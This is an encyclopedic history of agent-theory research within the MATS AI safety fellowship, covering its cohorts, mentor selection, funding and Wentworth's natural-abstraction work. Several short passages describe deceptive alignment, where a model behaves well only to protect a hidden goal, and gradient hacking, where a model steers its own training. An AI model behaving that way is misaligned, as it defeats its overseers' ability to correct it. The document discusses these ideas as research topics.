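# Agent theory in the MATS fellowship, 2021–2025: how its share rose and fell

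## What MATS is and what counts as agent theory

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a research fellowship in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. It pairs newcomers, called scholars (or, more recently, fellows), with established researchers for about ten weeks of work, most of it in Berkeley, California. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started it as a trial in late 2021. According to MATS, it had supported 213 scholars and 47 mentors by spring 2024.

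SERI started the trial to get more people working on alignment theory, the conceptual side of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The program was first called ML Alignment Theory Scholars. By 2023 the staff described MATS mainly as a program for research on present-day machine learning. The mathematical and conceptual study of agents, one part of the early theory, made up a growing share of the first cohorts and a shrinking share of the later ones. Most of the evidence about that change comes from MATS staff, mentors and alumni describing their own program, often to funders or applicants.

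### How a cohort comes together

MATS builds each cohort around its mentors. A cohort is made up of streams, each consisting of a mentor or mentor team, the research agenda they share, and the scholars who work on it. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues call this approach mentor-centric in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The staff choose mentors first, by criteria that have changed over the years, and the mentors then choose scholars by their own criteria. MATS works this way mainly because the staff think mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, and partly because funders' enthusiasm for the mentors helps determine how many scholars MATS can afford to take.

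Between the two choices, MATS gives each mentor a number of scholar slots (funded places), up to the maximum the mentor wants. In winter 2023–24, funds were short, and the staff compared what one more scholar would add in each stream. An experienced mentor might get four slots before a newer mentor got one, but the newer mentor could get a first slot before the experienced mentor got an eighth.

Applicants fill in a general form, choose streams, and answer questions set by the mentors. SERI used this process for summer 2022 and warned the next round of applicants that the questions were "potentially hard". Two years later, some mentors' problems took about ten hours, according to MATS's *Program Overview*. MATS told candidates for summer 2025 that mentors review their applications independently. Mentors' standards differ a good deal, and in winter 2023–24 their acceptance rates ranged from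 2.6% to 33%. By autumn 2026, people first applied to a broad track, such as "Theory" or "Empirical", and then to streams within it.

The research phase has lasted eight to twelve weeks. Scholars meet their mentor for an hour or more each week, write a research plan partway through, and present their results at a closing symposium. Some then continue in an extension. In 2024 the extension lasted about four months and had 36 scholars, up from 26 in the previous one. It now lasts six to twelve months. Mentors have a large say in who continues too, because MATS decides mostly by their endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan.

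MATS describes its recent practice as a "chain of trust": advisors select mentors, mentors select scholars, and scholars often select their projects. A scholar's own interests therefore influence the research only late in the process. In a survey of the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of scholars said they had total creative control over their research direction, about a quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. Even scholars with total control had joined a stream whose mentor the staff had already chosen. Applicants cannot create a new stream, though a stream can go unfilled if no applicant is suitable. One mentor that summer took nobody because no application met the bar. The staff also turn away some prospective mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, and MATS expected to take 80.

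The choice of mentors largely determines what a cohort studies, though a mentor can change subject and the stream's work then changes too. Mentors also take different numbers of scholars, so a field's share of the mentors can differ a good deal from its share of the scholars. In winter 2024–25, seven interpretability mentors had 18 scholars, while six governance mentors had eight.

### Agent theory and its neighbours

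Agent theory is mathematical or conceptual research on what agents, goals and abstractions are, done mostly without experiments on trained models. MATS has never had a category that exactly matches this definition. The closest was its "agency" track of winter 2024–25, which MATS described as modelling optimal agents, their interactions, and how some agents can be aligned with others.

Agent theorists differ from other safety researchers in the questions they ask about the same problem. For example, training might give an AI system a goal that its makers did not intend. An agent theorist asks what it means for a system to have a goal, and what kinds of training would produce one.

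Interpretability researchers look for the goal in a particular trained network's internal computations. For example, in a paper MATS lists for its winter 2022–23 scholars, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that had learned to solve mazes. They found eleven channels that tracked the location of the goal, and could partly steer the network by modifying them.

Evaluations test what a model does, or could do, when it has the opportunity, without examining its internals. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from the same cohort's list, uses 134 text adventure games assembled by Alexander Pan and colleagues to measure how often AI players seek power or behave unethically while pursuing a reward.

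Oversight and control is the study of how people could supervise a system that may have the bad goal, or limit the damage it does, without losing much of its usefulness. A lie detector by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues could help with that supervision. After a suspected lie, it puts a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model and feeds the answers to a simple classifier. It requires no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of the true answer.

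The same list includes a paper that uses the method of agent theory. Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues studied an expert who is scored on the accuracy of their forecasts. Under a "proper" scoring rule, the expert does best by reporting honest beliefs, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose it does, and let f(p) be the probability of the event after the expert announces p. The announcement matches the expert's later belief only at a fixed point, where p = f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the announcement with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point.

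For example, suppose that a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and that the penalty is the squared error. The only fixed point is p = 0.5, where the expected penalty is 0.25. If the expert instead reports 100%, the event's probability rises to 90% and the expected penalty drops to 0.1, so the expert does better with an inaccurate forecast. For events with two outcomes, if the forecast's influence is bounded, one can design a scoring rule whose best reports are arbitrarily close to a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this is impossible for more than two outcomes. The argument doesn't depend on how the expert is built, and the only experiments were simulations in a toy setting.

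### Where agent foundations came from

Agent foundations, the part of agent theory that seeks a formal account of agents embedded in the world they reason about, began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's technical agenda in the mid-2010s, and its title came to include the phrase "agent foundations". The textbook agent stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. It receives observations and takes actions, but nothing in the environment can otherwise affect it. A real machine is part of the world, is smaller than the world, and may have to reason about its own program. This causes problems for definitions that looked harmless. For example, an agent that knows its own program might have to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill by proving what each choice would bring.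 If it first finds a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, it takes the five. The agent ends up with the worse bill even though its reasoning is valid. Since it never takes the ten, the statement "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in ordinary logic, where any conditional with a false first half is true.

MIRI's researchers wanted to solve such problems before powerful AI arrived because they doubted that engineers could solve them by trial and error. A system more capable than its overseers might pass every test they could devise while pursuing a goal they did not intend, and a bad enough failure might rule out a second attempt. Someone would therefore need to know in advance which property to build in, and to have defined it. MATS makes a milder version of this argument in recruiting for its autumn 2026 theory track, stating as an assumption that scaling up current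 empirical techniques will not settle some of the hardest questions about agency, optimisation and trust.

Prosaic alignment has its own assumption, which is that advanced AI will resemble current machine-learning systems. If it does, experiments on current models are informative about later ones, and a theory of idealised agents may not describe anything a company ever builds. Much of the disagreement is about how far results on current models apply to more capable ones.

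### Borderline cases

Five kinds of work are borderline cases of agent theory, and its share of any cohort depends on whether one counts them.

Theory of deceptive alignment is about when training would produce a model that behaves well only to protect a different goal. The arguments are conceptual and concern goals, but the agents are products of machine-learning training, and researchers can try to build examples of them. Evan Hubinger, the trial's only mentor, is closely associated with this work. MATS listed him under evaluations for summer 2024.

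Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory holds that a trained agent's values are a collection of influences that different contexts activate. Older theory would instead describe the agent as maximising a single quantity. Shard theory began as conceptual work and soon led to experiments. The maze study, which Turner co-authored, found several context-dependent goals in one network. MATS counted shard theory as agency in winter 2024–25, but had placed Turner under interpretability one cohort earlier.

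Cooperative AI uses game theory to study how AI systems with different aims can avoid conflict. It was a separate track in summer 2024 and part of "agency" the following winter, so going by MATS's labels would make agency look new that winter, when the change was partly a renaming.

Singular learning theory, which began with the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses algebraic geometry to describe learning in models where many parameter settings compute the same function. It is as mathematical as anything in agent foundations, but its subject is the learning process. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS scholar in winter 2022–23 and a mentor a year later, has used it in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training.

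Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification. "Provable AI Safety" was one of the ten agendas that Rocket and colleagues counted in winter 2023–24. It is close to agent theory because researchers have to define safe behaviour before they can prove that a system behaves safely, but much of the remaining work is more familiar computer science.

The label "theory" is not enough to identify agent theory, because MATS's 2026 theory track includes streams on agent foundations but also on the mathematics of neural networks and on AI welfare, i.e., whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

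### The cohorts, 2021–2025

MATS counts the trial as its first program, which makes summer 2025 the eighth, although it also calls summer 2022 its first full-scale one.

| Cohort | Research phase | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Late 2021 (trial) | six weeks or more, to December 2021 | not stated | 1 |
| 2. Summer 2022 | 8 weeks, after 5 online | 31 | 7 |
| 3. Winter 2022–23 | 2 months, after 6 weeks online | 58 | 17 |
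| 4. Summer 2023 | 10 July–1 September 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| 5. Winter 2023–24 | early 2024 | 63 | 20 or 23 |
| 6. Summer 2024 | 17 June–23 August 2024 | about 90 | 40 |
| 7. Winter 2024–25 | 6 January–14 March 2025 | 77 | 38 |
| 8. Summer 2025 | 16 June–22 August 2025 | 98 | 57 |

The trial's size is uncertain. SERI announced ten to fifteen posts and said that each participant had written one, which suggests a group of about that size. MATS later claimed 213 scholars for all five cohorts, including the trial, but the other four, from summer 2022 to winter 2023–24, add up to 212. MATS presumably counted returning scholars once or left most of the trial out, so its total doesn't help establish the trial's size.

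The summer 2024 figures are round numbers from *Guang-Yuan Hao*, MATS's profile of one participant. The winter 2024–25 figures date from before the cohort began. For summer 2025, MATS reports 98 scholars and 57 mentors. It planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in summer 2026, then added its first autumn cohort as it moved to three programs a year.

The number of mentors grew faster than the number of scholars, so the ratio fell from more than four scholars per mentor in summer 2022 to fewer than two in summer 2025. A mentor on a later roster therefore represents less research than one on an earlier roster. Some of the drop in the ratio may come from shared supervision, since a stream with two mentors adds two names to the roster.

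Shared supervision might also explain the two mentor counts for winter 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues report 20 research mentors in their opening but 23 later, where they name seven returning mentors and sixteen new ones. They do not explain the difference. Because the names add up to 23, that is the safer figure for any mentor-by-mentor count. The choice changes the shares only a little, since three mentors are 15% of 20 and 13% of 23.

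## Late 2021 to early 2023: from a theory trial to the broadest theory roster

### The trial and its distillations

Evan Hubinger, the trial's only mentor, had been a research fellow at MIRI, but his subject was closer to machine learning. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, he discussed what would happen if a trained model were itself searching for ways to reach a goal other than the one its trainers had selected for. Most of the theory the trial's participants wrote about also concerned trained models rather than idealised agents.

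SERI described the six-week trial in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021). It ended with each participant writing a "distillation" that explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research). Hubinger picked the posts, and participants signed up for the ones that interested them. He then used the distillations to decide who would go on to do new research with a mentor. SERI also asked readers to vote and comment, and invited researchers whom Hubinger knew to take on an author whose distillation they had liked.

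Few people seem to have reached the research stage. Ryan Kidd, a participant who now co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the pilot ended up with five people. All of them came from the first AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a reading course run by an effective altruism group in Cambridge. They read part-time for six weeks, then did research projects for about two months. SERI had planned to publish 10 to 15 distillations, so Kidd's five are probably the participants who reached the research stage, which must have run into 2022.

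At least eight distillations appeared that December, and only one of the eight is clearly agent theory. It is about the natural abstraction hypothesis, John Wentworth's conjecture that many different learners would arrive at the same summaries of the world. The participant collected evidence for and against the hypothesis from several fields, and suggested testing it through interpretability and neuroscience as well as Wentworth's own research.

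Three more deal with goals or strategy and could count under a loose definition. One is about gradient hacking, in which a model would influence its own training to keep its current goal. A reader asked whether the proposed examples would work in a toy neural network, or whether training would find a way around them. Another is about how the pressures of training might shape an agent's motivations, and much of it summarises a series by Richard Ngo. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) compares views of Paul Christiano's assumption that, roughly, whatever an AI with bad goals could do to gain influence, people with well-behaved AI could do too. Hubinger had worked with Christiano as an intern at OpenAI.

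The other four are further from agent theory. *Introduction to inaccessible information* explains another of Christiano's ideas, that a model may hold information about its own decisions that its overseers can't easily extract. *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) covers a method for analysing how risky a system's outputs are. *Evidence Sets* (2021) is about the inductive biases of advanced AI that resembles present systems, meaning the kinds of solution that its training method tends to favour.

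The fourth, Cameron Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021), argued that a full understanding of the brain's algorithms would show how to build an intelligent system at least as well aligned with human values as a typical person. Berg wanted researchers to concentrate on the algorithms behind theory of mind (working out what others think and feel) and affective empathy (coming to feel it too). Hubinger objected in the comments that an AI would very likely get theory of mind "for free", since it needs that to predict people well. He saw a more concrete case for studying how humans come to have empathy, because prediction doesn't require it. Berg replied that it might also matter for safety whether an AI's understanding of people generalises the way a human's does.

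One of the eight posts is agent theory on a strict reading, and four are on a loose reading. "Theory" in the program's original name meant conceptual work of any kind. MATS included other subjects from the start, and the share of agent theory rose later.

### Summer 2022: six announced mentors

By early 2022 Kidd had moved from participant to organiser, and he chose the summer's mentors. He told Into AI Safety that he mostly picked people whose writing had influenced him during the trial, or who were spending time at the Berkeley offices of Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. SERI announced Hubinger, Wentworth, Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Alex Gray. Some already had links to the trial. A participant had written about Wentworth's hypothesis, for example, and Gao had given feedback on the gradient-hacking post. Kidd cites Gray as someone he knew from the Lightcone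 offices. He later thought choosing mentors like this was "a very arbitrary way" to influence the future of AI safety.

Wentworth was the clearest agent theorist of the six. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), released just as applications closed, he described a plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with examples ranging from bacteria to financial markets. Armstrong arguably counts too, because he had worked on formal models of human preferences and on how an AI should extend its goals to unfamiliar situations. Hubinger is a borderline case because of his work on deceptive alignment. Barnes went on to found METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Gao was known for work on large language models. That makes two agent theorists among the six, or three with Hubinger. MATS later counted seven mentors for the summer, so someone must have joined after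 the announcement.

SERI said it ran the program this way partly because it considered alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", i.e., without an agreed approach, and wanted to support many different agendas "to decorrelate failure". If every agenda relies on the same assumption and the assumption is wrong, they all fail together. This is a good argument for including some agent theory even if one doubts that it will succeed, since agent theory depends less on advanced AI resembling present systems than prosaic alignment does. But this argument for breadth supports including experimental work just as much.

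SERI also believed that people learn to do alignment theory best by working one-to-one with a mentor, and that mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so it would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admitting a weak one. Applicants who passed the mentors' questions would read about a research agenda for four weeks, around ten hours a week, then spend two weeks on a research sprint with a mentor. If the sprint went well, they would go to Berkeley for eight weeks. For the first few months, SERI preferred them to work on the mentor's agenda rather than their own. It also wanted scholars to share housing and offices, and hoped an "alignment theory community" would grow out of this.

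One commenter worried that an undergraduate who failed the sprint would lose most of a summer, and that able but cautious people might therefore not apply. The commenter suggested two or three shorter sprints with different mentors, as some PhD programs let students rotate between laboratories. SERI's approach made more sense if a candidate suited only one mentor, which is perhaps more likely in agent theory, where the agendas have little mathematics in common.

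### Winter 2022–23: seventeen announced mentors

The summer cohort had about 30 places, and MATS then got funding for 60. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that the expansion made him choose mentors more carefully, because a field's early choices of research direction can have large "founder effects" on later work. He and his colleagues listed people who had thought about AI safety for a long time and asked them which researchers MATS should work with. Kidd doesn't date the expansion exactly, but 60 places fits the winter cohort, which had 58 scholars.

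SERI announced 17 mentors. The table groups them by what they were best known for at the time, which is only a rough guide to what they offered scholars.

| Closest field | Announced mentors, winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|
| Agent theory | Stuart Armstrong, Andrew Critch, Rebecca Gorman, Vivek Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Nate Soares, John Wentworth |
| Borderline | Jesse Clifton, Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo, Quintin Pope, Alex Turner |
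| Mainly machine-learning systems | Beth Barnes, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Neel Nanda |

Agent theorists were thus seven of the 17 announced mentors (41%), or 12 (71%) with the borderline cases. The equivalent summer figures were 33% and 50%. A few names could be classified differently. Krakovna has also written about why trained agents might seek power, and Critch's interests extended well beyond the theory of agents. Agent theory's share would still be larger than in the summer unless several names were moved out of the first row.

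The agent theorists were also more varied than before. Wentworth was still working on natural abstractions, and Kosoy was building a mathematical theory of agents with limited computing power. Soares, who had co-written MIRI's technical agenda, was now on the roster, as was Hebbar, who also worked at MIRI. Armstrong and Gorman had founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on how an AI's goals should carry over to new situations. Critch had come from agent foundations and was interested in interactions among many agents, both human and artificial. Among the borderline mentors, Turner and Pope offered shard theory, and Clifton worked on cooperative AI. These agendas shared little beyond their subject, so an applicant prepared for one could easily be unprepared for another.

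SERI set the same general terms for every stream. Mentors would choose the research directions at first, but SERI expected scholars to develop their own as the program went on. The ideal applicant had some technical research experience, preferably at postgraduate level, and knew the field about as well as someone who had finished the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. SERI advised that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several streams. It also let people apply with a research proposal independent of any mentor, though it expected to be more selective with them. A theorist whose interests matched none of the 17 mentors could still apply this way, which later applicants could not do.

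Some of the mentors' questions took a lot of reading. An applicant called Kay answered Hendrycks's questions in an undated post, *SERI MATS – Interdisciplinary AI Safety*. Hendrycks asked applicants to summarise two essays from the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, one about complex systems and one about safety research that makes AI more capable as a side effect. He gave bonus points for substantive discussion or disagreement. Hendrycks did not run a theory stream, but his question shows that even the more experimental mentors could select for conceptual reasoning.

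Several posts that link to SERI's winter announcement suggest what kind of work the agent theory streams attracted. Two, from 12 and 13 November 2022, explain and criticise Kosoy's PreDCA, a proposal for how an AI could work out whom it should help and what they want. A third, from later that month, is about "diamond alignment", the problem of getting an AI to pursue a deliberately simple goal such as making diamonds. A fourth, from March 2023, is about why counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened otherwise) are so hard to define. The links don't prove that scholars wrote the posts, but the timing fits, since the online training had started on 7 November, and the topics are all typical of agent foundations.

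Announced mentors did not always end up with scholars. Ngo took nobody into the research phase. MATS later gave a total of 17 mentors for the cohort, which matches the announced number but doesn't show that the same 17 people mentored. Someone could have replaced Ngo, or MATS could have counted the announced list. Turner did supervise research that winter, as the maze study shows. The roster is better evidence of what MATS was willing to offer than of what the 58 scholars did.

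### Who paid, who hosted, and what the FTX collapse changed

SERI could not fund the winter scholars itself. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and projects working on long-term risks, offered each scholar $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for the research phase. If all 58 did both, their stipends came to about $1.3 million. SERI ran the program with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university research groups. Lightcone and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, also supported the program. SERI told applicants that a two-month extension might take place in Berkeley or London.

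This was enough for agent theory. Theorists don't have to train models, so a stipend, a desk and a mentor covered most of what a stream required.

SERI expected graduates to join an existing organisation, continue in academia, or apply for a grant as an independent researcher. The employers it named included MIRI, Aligned AI, and Encultured AI, which Critch had co-founded. These small organisations couldn't have hired many people, so independent grants were probably more important to agent theorists than to scholars whose skills a large AI company might want. For grants, SERI named the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

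FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, four days after the winter training began. SERI had already announced its mentors and had planned to send applicants their decisions by 2 November, so the collapse can't explain who was on the roster. It also doesn't seem to have interrupted the program. Kidd said on Into AI Safety that MATS "never took any FTX funding", although a lot of FTX money was around in the summer of 2022. Leon Lang, a scholar that winter, later wrote that he did not remember any problems with stipend payments, though others' experiences may have differed. The winter cohort went ahead at nearly twice the size of the summer one.

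The collapse did more to change graduates' prospects, because it removed one of the two funders SERI had pointed them to. Those prospects were not good even before then. Kidd recalls that many people came to the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2022 and very few got jobs, which he attributes to timing, as though everyone had arrived about two years too early. Agent theorists had fewer potential employers than most, so losing a source of independent grants presumably hurt them more, though Kidd doesn't single them out.

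Kidd also says MATS is one of the few projects from that period to have survived. He credits this partly to running it like a conventional organisation, with a human resources department and a policy on community health. But he thinks his efforts to understand how Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, made its decisions probably mattered more. MATS then formed a mentor selection committee from the kinds of experts the funder would consult, and the funder gave it more money over time. When the podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, suggested that MATS was choosing mentors according to what would get funded, Kidd disagreed. He said the funder's grant managers had discussed research directions with MATS a good deal early on, but that MATS had made its own selections for at least the last two and a half years.

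Kidd says he had been studying the funder's decisions "from the very beginning", which would put the start of the effort before FTX failed. He doesn't connect the effort to FTX, though the loss of one large funder made the approval of another more valuable.

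## Natural abstractions and selection theorems: John Wentworth's stream

John Wentworth was the only clear agent theorist on all three of MATS's announced rosters for summer 2022, winter 2022–23 and summer 2023. He wanted to know what kind of thing a goal is, and how people could recognise one inside an AI system. His work on natural abstractions is about the concepts that goals refer to, and his work on selection theorems is about the kinds of agent that evolution, markets or training tend to produce.

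### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the details of a system and keeps the ones that are useful for prediction. An engineer can predict what a computer chip will do from the voltages at certain points, without following the individual electrons. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds would arrive at roughly the same summaries.

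Wentworth expects this mainly because most details have no predictable effect on anything far away. A mouse running from a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving. It can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise washes out the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different aims could ignore the hairs too.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, explained it with a box of gas. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one particle after a long time. Without a near-perfect simulation of the whole box, the best they can do is work out the average energy per particle and use the standard distribution of velocities for that energy. A far more intelligent predictor could do no better. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect, although they are much messier.

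The natural abstraction hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and families, and rarely about the positions of particles. If an AI system has the same concepts, researchers might be able to find them in its internals and use them to specify what it should do. Otherwise, they would have to translate human goals into concepts that have no human equivalent.

As everyday evidence for the hypothesis, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell also cite findings that different neural networks develop similar internal representations, but this is weaker evidence about minds in general because today's networks have similar designs and learn from similar data. The findings are also mixed,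 since Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found that different small networks trained on a group theory task learned different representations.

Words like "many" and "roughly" make the natural abstraction hypothesis hard to refute. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post inspired by conversations at an agent foundations fellowship, argues against the hypothesis. Another sceptic asked what would count as strong evidence against it, if examples of systems with different abstractions do not. One answer is to replace the general hypothesis with a theorem that has definite conditions, as Wentworth has tried to do.

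### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the parts of some system, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of each other given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** one can still recover Λ after removing any one of the parts.

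For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. A run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads, which changes the forecast for the next flip. Once the bias is known, earlier flips don't help predict later ones, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

The coin's bias approximately satisfies redundancy. Removing one flip hardly changes the estimate of the bias, and half the flips are enough for a fairly good estimate. If the true bias is 0.6, an estimate from any 500 flips has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, so either half will usually give an estimate between 0.56 and 0.64.

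Wentworth and Lorell use a stricter definition of redundancy, in which each part must determine Λ by itself. A single flip can't do this, but one can treat the first 500 flips as one part and the last 500 as the other. With only two parts, the definitions agree, since removing one part leaves just the other. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

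Even then, neither half is enough to estimate the bias to many decimal places, so a latent that both halves determine has to be a rounded version of it. But a bias known only to be 0.6 to the nearest tenth could be anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so an unusually high count in the first half still makes a high count in the second more likely. Finer rounding improves mediation but makes redundancy worse.

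Exact natural latents exist only when each part fully determines something they all share, and the parts are otherwise independent. Two copies of the same newspaper, each with its own coffee stains, come close, because both contain the same text and the stains on one are independent of the stains on the other. Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is temperature. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same reading, and the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent given that reading.

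Some ordinary concepts don't fit the definition easily. One reader asked Wentworth's critics about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but nobody could recover "three" from the rug alone. The reader suggested looking at many sets of three things instead, which would mean choosing different parts.

### From infinite systems to finite ones

This theory was still in an earlier form when Wentworth taught MATS scholars. By early 2023 he had been working with redundancy and a version of mediation, but his main results were for infinite systems. One of them used a process that starts with infinitely many variables, erases one and redraws it at random given the values of all the others, then does the same to another variable, and so on. Any information that survives this indefinitely must have been present in many places at once. Wentworth claimed that,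 given the surviving information, nothing else about the system helps predict variables sufficiently far along the sequence.

Soares objected that the theorem has no consequences for a finite world, since "there are only finitely many windows". With infinitely many coin flips, the overall share of heads survives because redrawing one flip doesn't change it. With 1,000 flips, each redraw can shift the share by a thousandth, and enough redraws erase its starting value. No useful information survives exactly, although the bias seemed like a good abstraction of the 1,000 flips. Soares also found a case in which the infinite result was not the limit of the finite ones. He still thought someone could probably repair the theorem.

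Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan made the same objection in a longer critique, for which they worked out formal proofs of some of Wentworth's results. Lang was a MATS scholar that winter, and Jenner later became a mentor. Wentworth agreed with them about finite systems. He said he had kept his proofs informal because he did not yet know the right way to handle approximations, and formalising the wrong version would have been a waste. The three accepted part of this but thought more precision would have led him to true results faster. Wentworth later conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

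The 2025 paper addresses this objection, but it came out about two years after Wentworth's last MATS cohort, so his scholars could not have learned or applied its theorems. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with their own latent variable, and both latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

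A natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain all the information they share. That includes Alice's latent, since she can read it off either X₁ or X₂.

The converse also holds. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, it is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

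The approximate version measures errors in bits. Let m be the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Bob's latent is known, and let r be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only one of the observables. Then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, the translation works in the other direction too.

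Wentworth and Lorell work through an example of the inequality in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and the uncertainty about one batch's majority after seeing the other is about 0.058 bits on average. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so m = 0, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful count of the errors halves this bound.

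Several older objections still apply, including one from Jenner and his colleagues that what counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into variables. For example, one can describe a cloud of particles by each particle's position, or by the centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, and the two descriptions spread the same information differently. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world. Jenner and his colleagues doubted this because the centre-of-mass description also seems reasonable. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division. Even temperature's redundancy depends on that division, because a large chunk of gas reveals the temperature and a single molecule hardly does.

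The theorem also leaves out how an agent represents its latents. Even if Alice has a guarantee that Bob's concepts contain hers, she still has to find the translation. Wentworth had accepted in 2023 that his results didn't cover representation, and he said he was working on it. The theorem doesn't cover learning either, such as how much data or computation an agent would need to find a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument, but no proof, that agents with limited memory will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation.

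Jenner and his colleagues also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project, even though Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly empirical. They thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether networks converge. Wentworth answered that he had run simple checks on small image-recognition networks in the summer of 2022. He said he had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that it was hard to know what an experiment on the remaining details would be measuring. He also thought interpretability needed the theory, because researchers could already see every operation in a network and understand its inputs, but still couldn't explain what was happening inside the network.

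This last reply is a good argument that interpretability lacks something, but it gives less reason to think natural abstractions will supply it. The experiments would help support that second claim.

### Selection theorems

A selection theorem is a result about what structure a system must have if a given selection pressure produced it. The pressure doesn't have to be biological. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an entry in a student contest, gives examples such as a researcher keeping some agent designs and scrapping others, and traders going bankrupt if they trade badly.

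Wentworth proposed the research program in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He wanted to find the "type signature" of an agent, a programming term for the kinds of input and output a piece of code has. Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but some take the outcomes to be the results of bets and others take them to be complete states of the world. Human goals seem to be about things in people's own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, and natural abstractions might explain what those things are. Wentworth recommended the program to newcomers partly because they could contribute without first reading everything else on alignment, which also suited a fellowship as short as MATS.

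In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, he listed results that already fit the description. One of them is the Kelly criterion, a rule for gamblers and investors. Suppose someone can bet at even odds, again and again, on an event with a 60% chance of happening. If they stake a fraction f of their wealth each time, the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest at f = 0.2, where it is about 0.020. At f = 0.6 it is about −0.085. After 100 bets with the typical 60 wins, a person who started with $100 and staked 20% each time has about $750. A person who staked 60% has about two cents.

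The reckless bettor nevertheless has the higher expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.12 per bet, compared with 1.04 for the cautious bettor. A few very lucky runs raise the average, but nearly everyone who bets this way is ruined. Bettors who maximise expected log wealth eventually end up richer than those with any essentially different strategy, with probability 1. Wentworth liked this example because it predicts which bettors will be left without giving any reason why they *ought* to care about log wealth.

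The Kelly criterion shows very little about a trained neural network. It applies to agents that make a series of independent bets with compounding gains. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a single network to reduce its errors, and the network has no wealth to stake. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem is only about behaviour. A program that always stakes 20% does as well in this game as one that estimates the probability, calculates the logarithms and chooses the best stake. Someone who saw only the winners' bets couldn't tell which programs had a goal or a model of the world.

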